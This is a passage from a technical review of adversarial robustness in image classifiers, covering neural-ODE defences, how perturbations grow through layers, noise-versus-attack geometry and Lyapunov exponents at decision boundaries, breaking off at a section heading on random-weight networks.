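Li, Zou and Liu raise the basin objection in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (2022), arguing that SODEF will converge to the wrong features if the extractor delivers them. Their network, ASODE, therefore applies the differential equation to the image itself. The equation should turn a perturbed image back into the clean one, which a separate network then classifies. They train the equation to leave clean images unchanged and to return slightly altered copies to their originals, with penalties similar to SODEF's. The equation may also change slowly with time.

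This removes the unprotected extractor but not the limit on the radius. Li, Zou and Liu prove that if every clean image is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, sufficiently small perturbations disappear as time goes to infinity. They also assume that each clean image is surrounded by other clean images. These assumptions contradict each other, because a neighbouring image that is itself an equilibrium stays where it is instead of converging to the first. The equation can make a finite set of training images stable in this sense, but the theorem then gives no guarantee for a new test image.

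The reported improvement over SODEF is also small. Under PGD, ASODE had 57.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.59% for SODEF. Kang and colleagues published the same SODEF figure for a perturbation limit of 0.1, but Li, Zou and Liu state a limit of 0.031, so the two networks may not have faced the same attack. In their main experiments, Li, Zou and Liu used only PGD and the one-step attack, which had already made SODEF look more robust than it was.

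*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) applies SODEF's penalties to detecting images unlike those the network was trained on. Its system, AROS, starts with an adversarially trained extractor. It models the features of each known class as a Gaussian distribution and samples points from the low-density regions to stand in for the features of unfamiliar images. A neural ODE block then learns to pull familiar and unfamiliar features towards different equilibria.

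The results use AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, AROS scored 88.2% on clean images and 80.1% under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. Under the same attack, the best purpose-built detector in the comparison scored 37.8%, and a SODEF classifier converted into a detector scored up to 65.3%. AutoAttack reduced AROS's score to 78.9%, and the later Adaptive AutoAttack reduced it to 76.4%. Despite its name, Adaptive AutoAttack is a general-purpose method that wasn't designed for this defence. When Mirzaei and Mathis doubled the limit to 16/255, AROS scored 70.3% under PGD.

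Replacing the adversarially trained extractor with an ordinary one reduced the score under PGD from 80.1% to 56.7%. Replacing the training objective that contains the stability penalties with an ordinary classification loss reduced it to 17.6%. This is better evidence for stability than SODEF's comparison of final layers. But the ordinary loss may also have made the gradients easier to follow, in which case part of the drop would reflect a more effective attack. One could check this by computing strong attacks on the version without the penalties and transferring them to AROS, much as Croce and colleagues did with SODEF. Mirzaei and Mathis report that AROS outperformed two other detectors under three general transfer attacks, which is encouraging but a less direct test of this explanation.

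The robustness figures for ASODE and AROS come from the researchers who designed those defences. An independent team has tested SODEF and closed-loop control with attacks chosen for each defence, but only the attack on closed-loop control used the defence's own computations.

Research on the general approach continues, for example in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025). The most relevant advance for the missing radius is *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026), which constructs neural ODEs whose basin is known exactly. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere in the basin and always decreasing along a trajectory. The network learns V together with the equation, and the design ensures that the basin is exactly the set of points where V is below 1. Computing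 V for a feature is therefore enough to check whether it will converge to the equilibrium.

So far, the method handles only one equilibrium, and its tests cover three two-variable systems. A classifier like SODEF would need several equilibria, which the paper leaves to future work. Even with a known basin for every class, a guarantee for images would require a bound on how far the extractor can move the features.

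## How noise and adversarial perturbations grow through the layers

The effect of a perturbation on a network's features depends on its direction as well as its size. Random noise spreads over all directions, so the network scales it by an average amount, while an attacker can look for the direction that the network amplifies most. Several researchers have tracked both kinds of perturbation through trained networks to see where they diverge.

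### Average and worst-case gain

Let J, with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, be the Jacobian from n input values to the features at some layer. If a small perturbation δ has the component αᵢ along the input direction that belongs to sᵢ, the features change by a distance of

√(α₁²s₁² + α₂²s₂² + …).

Isotropic noise favours no direction, so each squared component is ‖δ‖²/n on average. Its typical gain is therefore the root mean square

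√((s₁² + s₂² + …)/n),

while an attacker who puts the whole perturbation along the first direction gets a gain of s₁.

A layer with 3,072 features that stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the others unchanged makes an attack along that direction ten times longer, but typical noise only 1.6% longer. Three such layers that stretch the same direction multiply the attack by 1,000 and the noise by 18. After that, both grow tenfold per layer, because the noise now lies mostly along the stretched direction. The attack can never grow more than √n times as much as the noise, where n is the number of features, so the limit here is about 55.

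For a single score, the ratio is exactly √n, because a Jacobian with one row has only one non-zero singular value. Fawzi and colleagues found the same factor for flat boundaries. With n = 3,072, an attack moves a linear score about 55 times as far as typical noise of the same norm. With ten scores, the Jacobian has at most ten non-zero singular values, so the ratio is at least √(3,072/10), or about 17.5.

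For small perturbations, these limits apply to every differentiable ten-class network whose scores respond to the input, whether or not its layers are stable. A large gap between the effects of noise and attack at the output therefore does not show that propagation is unstable. The layers only determine where the gap appears. If the hidden layers only rotate the features, the noise and attack perturbations stay equal in size until the final linear layer, where the whole gap appears.

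### Following perturbations through trained networks

In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that much of the gap appeared in the later layers of the trained networks they studied. They tested residual networks with 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10 test images, perturbed either by a one-step gradient attack that changed the label or by random noise of the same size. They measured how far the features had moved from their clean values after each residual layer. These layers form three stages, each with a different feature size.

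In the first two stages of the 110-layer network, the noise and the adversarial perturbation both mostly grew, but the adversarial perturbation grew faster. In the third stage, the noise shrank, while the adversarial perturbation grew sharply near the end.

The singular values help explain this difference. In an ordinary residual layer, most of them were close to 1, and they hardly varied from image to image. The number above 1 fell slightly with depth, so a perturbation could grow in fewer directions. But the adversarial perturbation, unlike the noise, had become much more closely aligned with the direction that the last layer stretched most. In the third stage, more and more singular values were zero, so these layers erased many directions. That would reduce the average gain and could explain why the noise shrank.

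Rothauge and colleagues tried only the one-step attack, and they write that a deeper explanation of the late jump is still missing. Their selection of perturbations may partly explain the jump. They followed only attacks that changed the label, which depends on the features that leave the last stage. Perturbations that stayed small there would rarely have changed the label, so the researchers would have excluded most of them.

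Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured relative changes instead. For each channel (the output of one filter in a layer), they divided the total absolute change by the total absolute value of the clean output. The table shows this sensitivity ratio on CIFAR-10 under PGD for the last four convolutional layers of VGG-16, a network without skip connections.

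| Layer | Ordinary training, limit 1/255 | Ordinary training, limit 8/255 | Adversarial training, limit 1/255 | Adversarial training, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

In the ordinary network, the ratio rose layer by layer under attack. Under Gaussian noise, it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again, so noise does not simply die out with depth. Under PGD at 8/255, the ordinary network classified 0.1% of the images correctly and the adversarially trained one 37.2%.

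A ratio of 1.88 means the change is almost twice as large as the clean features, so the linear formula no longer applies. Raising the perturbation limit from 1/255 to 8/255 multiplied the ratio at layer 13 by 1.7 in the ordinary network and by 6 in the adversarially trained one. Zhang and colleagues think the intermediate layers of the ordinary network remove some of the perturbation. Its features may also have already changed about as much as they could at the lower limit.

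The ratio jumps after each ReLU activation, for example from 1.54 to 20.59 at layer 12. They also conclude from this that ReLU amplifies errors, but ReLU can never increase the difference between two numbers. The ratio jumps because ReLU turns negative values into zero, which makes the clean output in the denominator smaller.

### A few large shifts

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, asked whether growth is spread over the whole network or concentrated in a few places. Let d(k) be the squared distance between the clean and perturbed features after k layers, divided by the number of features at that point. Their measure of amplification is

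A(k) = d(k+1) / (d(k) + 0.0001).

For each transition between layers, they measure the amplification under harmless changes to the image (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise) and set a reference limit at the average plus three standard deviations. They hypothesize that the amplification under an attack exceeds this limit in at least one transition, and that a few transitions account for much of the sum of all the A(k).

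The experiments covered 12 combinations of four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). The attacks were the one-step gradient attack, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. On average, 87.51% of attacked images exceeded at least one limit, compared with 3.57% of harmlessly changed images. The largest A(k) made up 70.17% of the sum on average, and between 51% and 90% in each combination.

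The depth at which the largest shift occurred varied with the dataset and architecture. On CIFAR-10, it was most often at the final transition, from the last features to the scores. On CIFAR-100, and for the ResNets on ImageNet, it was usually at the transition into the last convolutional stage. For the VGG networks on ImageNet, it was usually at the first stage.

The 70% figure is easy to misread because the study adds the growth factors of the transitions, whereas growth multiplies from layer to layer. If one transition multiplies the squared distance by 10 and another by 0.1, the first accounts for 99% of the sum, even though the perturbation has not grown overall. Dividing by the number of features also inflates A(k) for transitions into narrow layers. If 512 features feed ten scores and the change keeps its length, A(k) is about 51. This may be one reason the final transition so often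 ranked first on CIFAR-10. The division does not affect the comparison with harmless changes, because the reference limit includes the same factor.

The perturbations in that comparison also differ in size. Flipping an image changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, and a perturbation that starts out large has less room to grow, so size may explain some of the difference between 3.57% and 87.51%. Rothauge and colleagues avoided this problem by making the noise and the attack the same size.

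The pattern also had many exceptions, as about 24% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 20% of the AutoAttack images exceeded no limit. Some of those AutoAttack images may have been ones that the attack leaves unchanged. Yun and colleagues say that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the setting.

A detector based on this idea identifies attacked images by looking for inconsistencies between layers. With the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, a PGD attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded on 77% to 79% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. This evidence is indirect because the detector does not measure A(k) itself, but it suggests that an attacker can often change the label without causing the usual inconsistencies between layers.

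### Corrupted images

Two studies from 2026 examine noise, fog, blur and similar corruptions layer by layer. One of them, *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues), divided the change in each channel of a trained ResNet-18 by the change in the image, and called a channel robust if this ratio was below a chosen threshold. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of robust channels fell with depth. Rothauge and colleagues had seen noise shrink in the last stage, but they measured the total change in a different network, so the results do not directly conflict.

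Yang and colleagues then kept either the more robust or the less robust half of the channels in the network's first stage, set the others to zero, and trained a new linear layer on clean images to predict the classes. Accuracy dropped less from clean to corrupted images when they kept the more robust half, with similar results for 15 types of corruption. This suggests that early stability matters to the final prediction. However, comparing drops in accuracy can be misleading, because a network that does worse on clean images has less accuracy to lose.

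The other study, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), follows a ResNet-18 during training. In the shallow layers, the features of clean and corrupted images were most alike early in training and then became less alike. In the deeper layers, the similarity fluctuated without a clear trend.

The researchers then tried to preserve the early state in a ResNet-50. The ordinary network correctly classified 39.2% of the images in ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. Freezing the shallow layers early in training raised this to 42.5%. Returning them to an earlier state partway through training, then updating them only slowly, raised it to 43.1%. These results suggest that the shallow layers affect robustness, but early and late weights differ in more than stability, so stability may not explain the gains. The experiments also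 tested only natural corruptions, so they do not show whether the same changes would help against an attack.

### Tolerating noise but failing under attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain the difference between noise and attack without referring to layers at all. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance r from an image with n values. If noise is uniform within a ball of radius R around the image, where R is at least r, they prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

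½ (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

They also trained small convolutional networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. The median test accuracy was 95.8%, and a gradient attack could fool the networks on 90% of test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls of several sizes. The table shows the share of images on which at least one random perturbation fooled the network, alongside the theoretical limit for a single perturbation.

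| Noise radius relative to the attack | Limit for one perturbation, flat boundary | Images with at least one error in 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 times | about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | about 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

Noise twice as large as the attack almost never changed a label. Sutton and colleagues call such a classifier probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable, meaning that a small harmful perturbation exists but random sampling is extremely unlikely to find one.

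For noise ten times the attack's size, however, the flat-boundary formula predicts errors on at most 0.02% of images in 2,000 trials, far below the observed 40.57%. The boundaries may bend towards the images, or the attack may have missed closer boundaries. If the nearest boundary were half as far away as estimated from the attack, noise of this size would cross it about once in 360 trials.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry in the opposite direction, inferring the distance to the boundary from errors in noise. Let σ now be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to each pixel value, and μ the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to a flat boundary can cross it, and that part also has standard deviation σ. The boundary must therefore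 lie at distance

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, which is 24 times as large.

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of an image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for most images. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. For most images, then, adversarial examples were about as close as the errors in noise would suggest, so no strangely shaped boundary is needed to explain them. Networks with random weights are also nearly linear around a typical input.

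The formula can fail at the clean image when the boundary is curved, but a version of it still holds for noisy copies. If the error rate is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary.

The two accounts agree when the boundary is roughly flat, and differ mainly in the amount of noise they cover. If the boundary is 0.23 from the input, noise twice as long as the attack has a standard deviation of about 0.008 per value, so the boundary is 28 standard deviations away. At σ = 0.1, it is only 2.33 standard deviations away. The same classifier can therefore make no errors in thousands of trials at the lower noise level and still fail 1% of trials at the higher one. Errors in strong noise are a sign of nearby adversarial examples, which can exist even when weak noise causes no errors.

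This geometry may also explain why training with noise does so little to protect against attacks. Weak noise almost never crosses the boundary, so training on it does little to move the boundary. If the noise is strong enough to cross often, it also obscures the image. Noise needs a σ of about 0.21, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, to reach a boundary at distance 0.5 in 1% of trials. Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large noise did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attack and greatly reduced accuracy.

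Ford and colleagues were more successful. Training with noise of up to σ = 0.4 increased the average distance to the nearest error, though by less than adversarial training did. The findings are compatible, because an attack may still succeed on most images even if it needs larger perturbations.

### Whether growth causes the misclassification

A linear classifier has no hidden layers in which a perturbation could grow, but it is still much more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations than to random noise of the same size. In a deep network, growth through the layers may cause the misclassification, or it may only reflect the changed decision.

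The margin inequality implies some of the growth from the changed label alone. Measurements at each layer show how the network divides the required growth among its layers, but this division depends partly on the scale of each layer's activations. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but the perturbation then grows ten times more in that layer and ten times less in the next. This rescaling affects raw distances but not comparisons with noise of the same size.

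A perturbation can also grow after the decisive error. In the earlier example of the equation dy/dt = y − y³, the attacked feature had crossed to the wrong class before the equation enlarged the perturbation.

Replacing the attacked features with clean ones does not show whether the perturbation's growth caused the error, because copying the clean image's last features into the network restores the correct label whatever the cause. A more informative test would change the weights of the layer where the perturbation grows sharply, so that the layer stretches its leading directions less, while keeping clean accuracy and margins about the same, and then compute new attacks on the modified network.

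One could test whether amplification causes the vulnerability by reducing a layer's gain in the directions where adversarial perturbations grow. If it does, the smallest successful perturbation should become larger. If the growth only reflects the changed decision, that perturbation should stay about the same size and grow in some other layer instead. As a control, one could reduce the gain by the same amount in randomly chosen directions.

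Zhang and colleagues came closest to this experiment. They multiplied the outputs of the 10% most sensitive channels by a constant and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of other channels. With a factor of 0.95, the two versions had similar accuracy on clean images, but the one with damped sensitive channels did better under attack. With a factor of about 0.7, the version with damped sensitive channels could no longer classify even clean images. The channels that carry the perturbation evidently also carry much of the information the network needs.

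They also added a penalty on changes in the sensitive channels to adversarial training, which raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 37.4% to 39.6%. Penalising all channels gave 37.9%, and penalising random ones gave 35.5%. The choice of channels mattered, which supports a causal role for amplification, but the improvement was small next to that from adversarial training. Closed-loop correction, which pulls the features back at every layer, lost most of its apparent benefit when the attack accounted for the correction. None of these interventions isolates the effect of amplification, because damping channels, retraining weights and correcting features can all change the margin as well.

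## Lyapunov exponents and decision boundaries

How much a small perturbation grows depends on both the input and the layers. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, a tool from the study of chaotic systems, expresses the largest gain at a given input as an average growth rate per layer. Researchers mapped this exponent across the inputs of trained networks and found that it is often highest at the boundaries between classes. A classifier may need this expansion to separate the classes, so stability at every input may be the wrong goal.

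### Computing the exponent

A layer of a plain network has the Jacobian DW, where W is its weight matrix and D the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. For L such layers, the Jacobian is the product

J = D(L)W(L) ⋯ D(2)W(2) D(1)W(1).

If s₁ is the largest singular value of J, the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

λ = (1/L) ln s₁.

(This λ is not an eigenvalue.) For a neural ODE, the running time takes the place of L.

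With λ = 0.2 and 16 layers, some small perturbation grows by a factor of e^3.2, or about 25. With λ = −0.2, every small perturbation shrinks to 4% of its length or less. At λ = 0, the most amplified perturbation keeps its length, and physicists call such a network critical. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) shows that the exponent passes smoothly through zero in random networks as an expanding activation function gradually replaces a contracting one.

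The exponent uses the singular values of the whole product, so it captures growth that the eigenvalue condition misses. Both eigenvalues of the earlier matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) are −1, but its exponent over one unit of time is +1.31, which corresponds to the 3.7-fold growth found before.

When networks differ in depth, the total growth Lλ is a better measure of sensitivity than λ, which divides that growth by L. A gain of 25 gives λ = 0.2 in 16 layers but 0.8 in four, although the output is equally sensitive in both. The exponent also describes only very small perturbations around one input, and an attacker can change the input enough to reach a region where the gain is different.

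### Ridges between the classes

In *Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents of Deep Neural Networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2024) mapped the exponent for fully connected networks with tanh activation. Their first data set had 40,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating the two classes. They trained a single output towards +1 for one class and −1 for the other by minimising the squared error. Every network classified at least 98% of the points correctly.

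In narrow, deep networks, the exponent was large and positive along a thin ridge that followed the circle. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge, so a small change in the input across the boundary changed the output a lot. In fluid mechanics, similar ridges mark the barriers between regions of fluid that move separately.

Adding layers made the ridge stand out more, but the total growth on it, Lλ, levelled off. Storm and colleagues attribute this to training, which requires a fixed difference in output between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary, so no further expansion is needed once the network produces that difference. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, they report that the growth levelled off at a higher value when the data points were packed more densely, as this explanation predicts.

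Adding neurons to each layer made the ridge disappear. For deep networks, the total growth on the boundary was close to a constant, C₁, whatever the number of neurons N. In the centre of the plane, away from the boundary, it was roughly

ln N − C₂L,

where C₂ is another constant. The centre becomes as sensitive as the boundary when ln N = C₁ + C₂L, so the width at which the ridge disappears grows exponentially with depth. Beyond that width, the hidden layers spread the inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer can separate the classes by itself. Storm and colleagues checked this with a two-layer network whose hidden weights stayed random. Its error fell as they made it wider, though it remained higher than that of a fully trained network.

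Storm and colleagues suggest that the loss of the ridges may explain why wider networks resist attacks better. But the ridges disappear because sensitivity elsewhere rises to the same level. On MNIST, too, the average exponent became positive as the network grew wider, while the variation between images shrank towards zero. The hidden layers of a very wide network therefore expand perturbations around almost every image. If the network is still more robust, its output layer must be insensitive to much of that expansion. Storm and colleagues did not compare the robust accuracy of narrow and wide networks.

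Their main MNIST network had 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons and an accuracy of 98.88%. To display its inputs in a plane, they inserted a layer of two neurons before the output and retrained only that layer and the output. The digits formed ten clusters, with small or negative exponents at the centres and much larger ones between the clusters. Images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and networks trained from different starting weights disagreed more about them. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

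Storm and colleagues also followed an attack that turned a 9 into a 4. The exponent was small at the original image, rose as the attack approached the decision boundary and fell again on the other side. The attack's direction correlated with the direction that the network stretched most. A clean image with a low exponent can therefore still be vulnerable, because the expansion may begin only a short distance away.

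### Why a sharp classifier has to expand distances

A network must expand some distances at the boundary if the classifier's scores have to change sharply there. Suppose two inputs from different classes lie 0.1 apart, and the network has to output +1 for one and −1 for the other. The output changes by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so the average gain along the line between the inputs is 20, and the gain must be at least 20 somewhere on that line. In a network with 16 layers, this corresponds to an exponent of about 0.19 or more, measured at the output.

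A contractive network could change its output by at most 0.1 between these inputs, but it could still classify both correctly, for instance with outputs of +0.05 and −0.05. Contraction therefore conflicts with sharp classification, where the scores reach a fixed separation, but not with correct labels. Multiplying the outputs by 20 restores the values +1 and −1 without changing any label, but the network as a whole is then no longer contractive. Reaching these values requires expansion in the hidden layers or the output layer.

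Measurements on other networks also suggest that accuracy does not require uniform contraction. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) examined networks built from self-attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. The most accurate networks had largest exponents slightly above zero, at about 0.1, and the values on CIFAR-10 were similar. At that rate, a perturbation grows about sevenfold in 20 steps. *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses expansion deliberately, sending data through a chaotic system that pulls nearby inputs apart and training only two linear layers.

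Robustness depends on how far the inputs are from the decision boundary, and high gain at the boundary is not a weakness in itself. For example, tanh(x) has a gain of 1 at x = 0 and tanh(100x) has a gain of 100, but both change sign there, so an attacker must move a given input the same distance to change its label under either function. A high-gain boundary midway between two classes therefore does less harm than a low-gain boundary close to the data.

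This weakens the claim that stable propagation explains robustness. Any sharp classifier has high gain somewhere between nearby inputs of different classes, even if its boundary is as far from both as possible. To attribute a network's vulnerability to unstable propagation, one would have to show that the instability puts the boundary in the wrong place.

### One classifier measured at different layers

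Storm and colleagues observed the ridges. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when high gain must mark the boundary. The answer depends on which quantity one treats as the network's output.

A two-class network usually computes a single score, called the logit, and converts it to the probability of the first class:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

The decision boundary is where the logit is 0 and the predicted probability p is 0.5. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, penalises a low probability for the correct class.

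Suppose the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction, the two means lie 2 apart, and both classes are equally common. The best boundary runs midway between the means. Let r be an input's distance from it, counted as positive on the first class's side. The input is then r − 1 from the first mean and r + 1 from the second, measured across the boundary, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

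((r + 1)² − (r − 1)²)/2 = 2r.

A network that minimises cross-entropy perfectly has a logit of 2r, so the logit's gain is 2 at every input. The gain of the probability p is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5. If the network instead minimises squared error with targets of +1 and −1, its score is 2p − 1, or tanh r, and the score's gain is twice that of the probability.

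| Distance from the boundary | Gain to the probability | Gain to the cross-entropy logit | Gain to the squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 2 | 0.071 |

The classifiers in all three columns have the same decision boundary, and the first two columns describe a single network. Its exponent is negative at every input when measured at the probability, so the network looks stable even on the boundary. If we measure one step earlier, at the logit, the exponent is positive everywhere and has no ridge. We therefore can't judge how robust this network is from the sign of its exponent.

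Even combining the local gain with the margin can give the wrong distance to the boundary. At r = 2, the probability is 0.982, which is 0.482 above its boundary value. Dividing this by the local gain of 0.035 gives a distance of 13.6, but the true distance is 2. The same calculation with the logit gives the correct answer, 4/2 = 2. The probability curve is nearly flat at r = 2 and steeper closer to the boundary, so its local slope underestimates how quickly an attack can succeed. Dividing by the largest gain, 0.5, gives 0.96, a valid but cautious lower bound on the distance, consistent with the margin inequality.

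Panahi and colleagues checked the theory with a tiny network trained on 20,000 points from two Gaussian classes. Its test accuracy was 83.67%, compared with 83.69% for the best possible classifier, and the gain of its probability peaked at 0.507, where the theory predicts 0.5. The theorem covers only equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread in every direction, and a network that has reached the ideal solution, so its result may not hold for an image classifier. But it does show that a good boundary need not have a ridge. The squared error that Storm and colleagues used to train on the points in the plane may have helped produce their ridges, but their MNIST network, whose outputs were probabilities, also had ridges in its hidden layers.

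With three classes, the gain of the probabilities can even be lowest at the boundary. Panahi and colleagues consider three Gaussian classes whose means form an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two of them, both have the same probability a, and the third has 1 − 2a. When a is above about 0.379, the gain is highest at the boundary, forming a ridge. Below that value, close to the point where all three classes meet, the gain rises on either side of the boundary, forming a valley. This happens because a step off the boundary there leaves the probability split mainly between the winning class and the third one, and probabilities respond more strongly when they are split between two classes than among three. In both cases, the most stretched direction still points straight across the boundary. A small trained network had the predicted valley at a = 0.35 and the predicted ridge at a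 = 0.40.

Hidden layers add another complication because the output may ignore some of their features. In one of the paper's examples, an input x produces two hidden features, tanh x and tanh(2(x − 1)), and the output uses only the first. The boundary is at x = 0, where the hidden features have a gain of 1.01. At x = 1 their gain is 2.04, but the gain of the feature that the output uses has fallen to 0.42. A map of the hidden layer's gain would therefore show a ridge near x = 1 instead of at the boundary. Growth in the hidden features, including the layer-by-layer growth measured under attack, is dangerous only if it reaches the scores.

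Panahi and colleagues also tried to move the hidden ridge onto the boundary. They trained a small network on the two-moons data, which form two interlocking crescents in a plane. They then continued ordinary training on one copy and trained another with added penalties on expansion away from the boundary, on expansion that does not affect the output, and on changes to the logit. In the ordinary copy, 19.2% of the test points had a higher hidden gain than the nearest point on the boundary, compared with 0.12% in the penalised copy. Both copies classified about 97% of the test points correctly.

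They also report that robustness improved, based on a rise in the typical estimated distance to the boundary from 0.95 to 2.18. This estimate is the logit divided by its local gain, and it can go wrong as the probability did in the example above. One of the penalties discouraged changes to the logit, and so to the boundary. The logit's gain also fell more steeply away from the boundary in the penalised copy than in the ordinary one, which can raise the estimate even if the boundary doesn't move. Before noise is added, each point in the usual version of the data lies within about 1.1 of the other crescent, so a typical distance of 2.18 isn't plausible unless the data were on a larger scale. Attacking both copies, or measuring the distances directly, would show whether the improvement is real.

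### Penalising large exponents during training

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, tried to improve robustness by penalising large exponents directly. They also used the two-moons data, with 4,000 training points. Each classifier was a neural ODE with two features, solved to time 10 in Euler steps of 0.1, followed by a linear layer. One version used the same weights throughout, while the other switched between five sets. After ordinary training with squared error, both had a ridge of large exponents close to the decision boundary. The ridge did not match the boundary exactly because the exponent did not include the final layer.

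The exponents over short intervals were largest early on, while the flow was straightening the curved boundary between the crescents. Later, it mostly pushed the classes further apart. Kuehn and Wöhrer therefore limited their penalty to the start of the flow. To the usual loss they added γ times the average, over the training points, of

max{λ(0, T₁), 0.05},

where λ(0, T₁) is the largest exponent from time 0 to time T₁ and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Exponents below 0.05 cost nothing extra, so with T₁ = 2 a perturbation can grow by about 11% before the penalty discourages further growth.

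When they applied the penalty to the whole interval, the exponents in the first version fell almost everywhere, but its predictions hardly changed. The features moved less, but the final layer, which the penalty did not cover, compensated by responding to smaller differences. The second version did not change much either. A network can thus have much smaller exponents and still make nearly the same predictions.

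Limiting the penalty to the early flow had more effect. Kuehn and Wöhrer used T₁ = 2 and γ = 2 for the first version, and T₁ = 6 and γ = 20 for the second. Parts of the ridge disappeared or blurred, and the band of low-confidence predictions around the boundary widened. They describe this as better adversarial robustness without loss of accuracy, but their preprint reports no attacks and no accuracy figures for clean or perturbed inputs.

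The band of low confidence can widen without the decision boundary moving farther from the data. For example, replacing the output tanh x by tanh(x/2) doubles the width of the band but leaves every label unchanged. This reduces confident mistakes near the boundary and, as Kuehn and Wöhrer suggest, might make attacks easier to detect, but an attacker who only wants to change the label needs the same perturbation as before. In two dimensions, one could easily measure each point's distance from the boundary before and after the penalty, which would settle whether the boundary had moved.

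They leave images to future work, where they expect to need several of the largest exponents instead of one. Computation is also an obstacle, because training has to differentiate the Jacobian, itself a derivative, and the compute needed for the penalty grows with the square of T₁. Reducing T₁ from 10 to 2 therefore cuts that compute by a factor of about 25.

Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, have already added a similar penalty to the training of image classifiers. Their penalty pulls the exponent towards a target value to keep the network critical, and they judged the result by ordinary test accuracy. De Marinis and Guglielmi report greater robustness to attacks on image data, but they used a stability bound on the neural ODE instead of a penalty on measured exponents.

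Penalizing the exponent at the training points may also work less well for images than for a small planar data set. With thousands of points in a plane, many training points lie near the boundary, so the penalty affects the ridge. Images are far sparser in their space, and most may lie where the exponent is already low, like the 9 that Storm and colleagues turned into a 4. A penalty computed only at the training images could then be small while the ridge remained a short distance away. To affect the ridge, training would also have to compute the exponent along the attacker's path.

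## Adversarial examples in networks with random weights

Training determines both how strongly a network's layers amplify a perturbation and where its decision boundary lies, so it is hard to tell which makes a trained network vulnerable. Random weights remove this difficulty, because propagation is well behaved even without training. Yet theorems from 2020 onwards show that a tiny perturbation can change the label a random network assigns.

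Training usually starts from weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, where n is the number of features entering the layer. A weighted sum of n features of size about 1 then also has size about 1, so the features neither explode nor vanish. Montanari and Wu (2022) prove in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that the gradients don't explode or vanish either. As the layers get wider, the average squared feature and the squared norm of the gradient at each layer each approach a fixed positive number.

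The networks in these theorems output a single score f(x), whose sign is the label. A small perturbation changes the score by at most about ‖∇f(x)‖ times the perturbation's length. This gradient norm is of order 1, even though the hidden layers are not contractive, since a square random matrix stretches some direction about twofold.

### One step along the gradient

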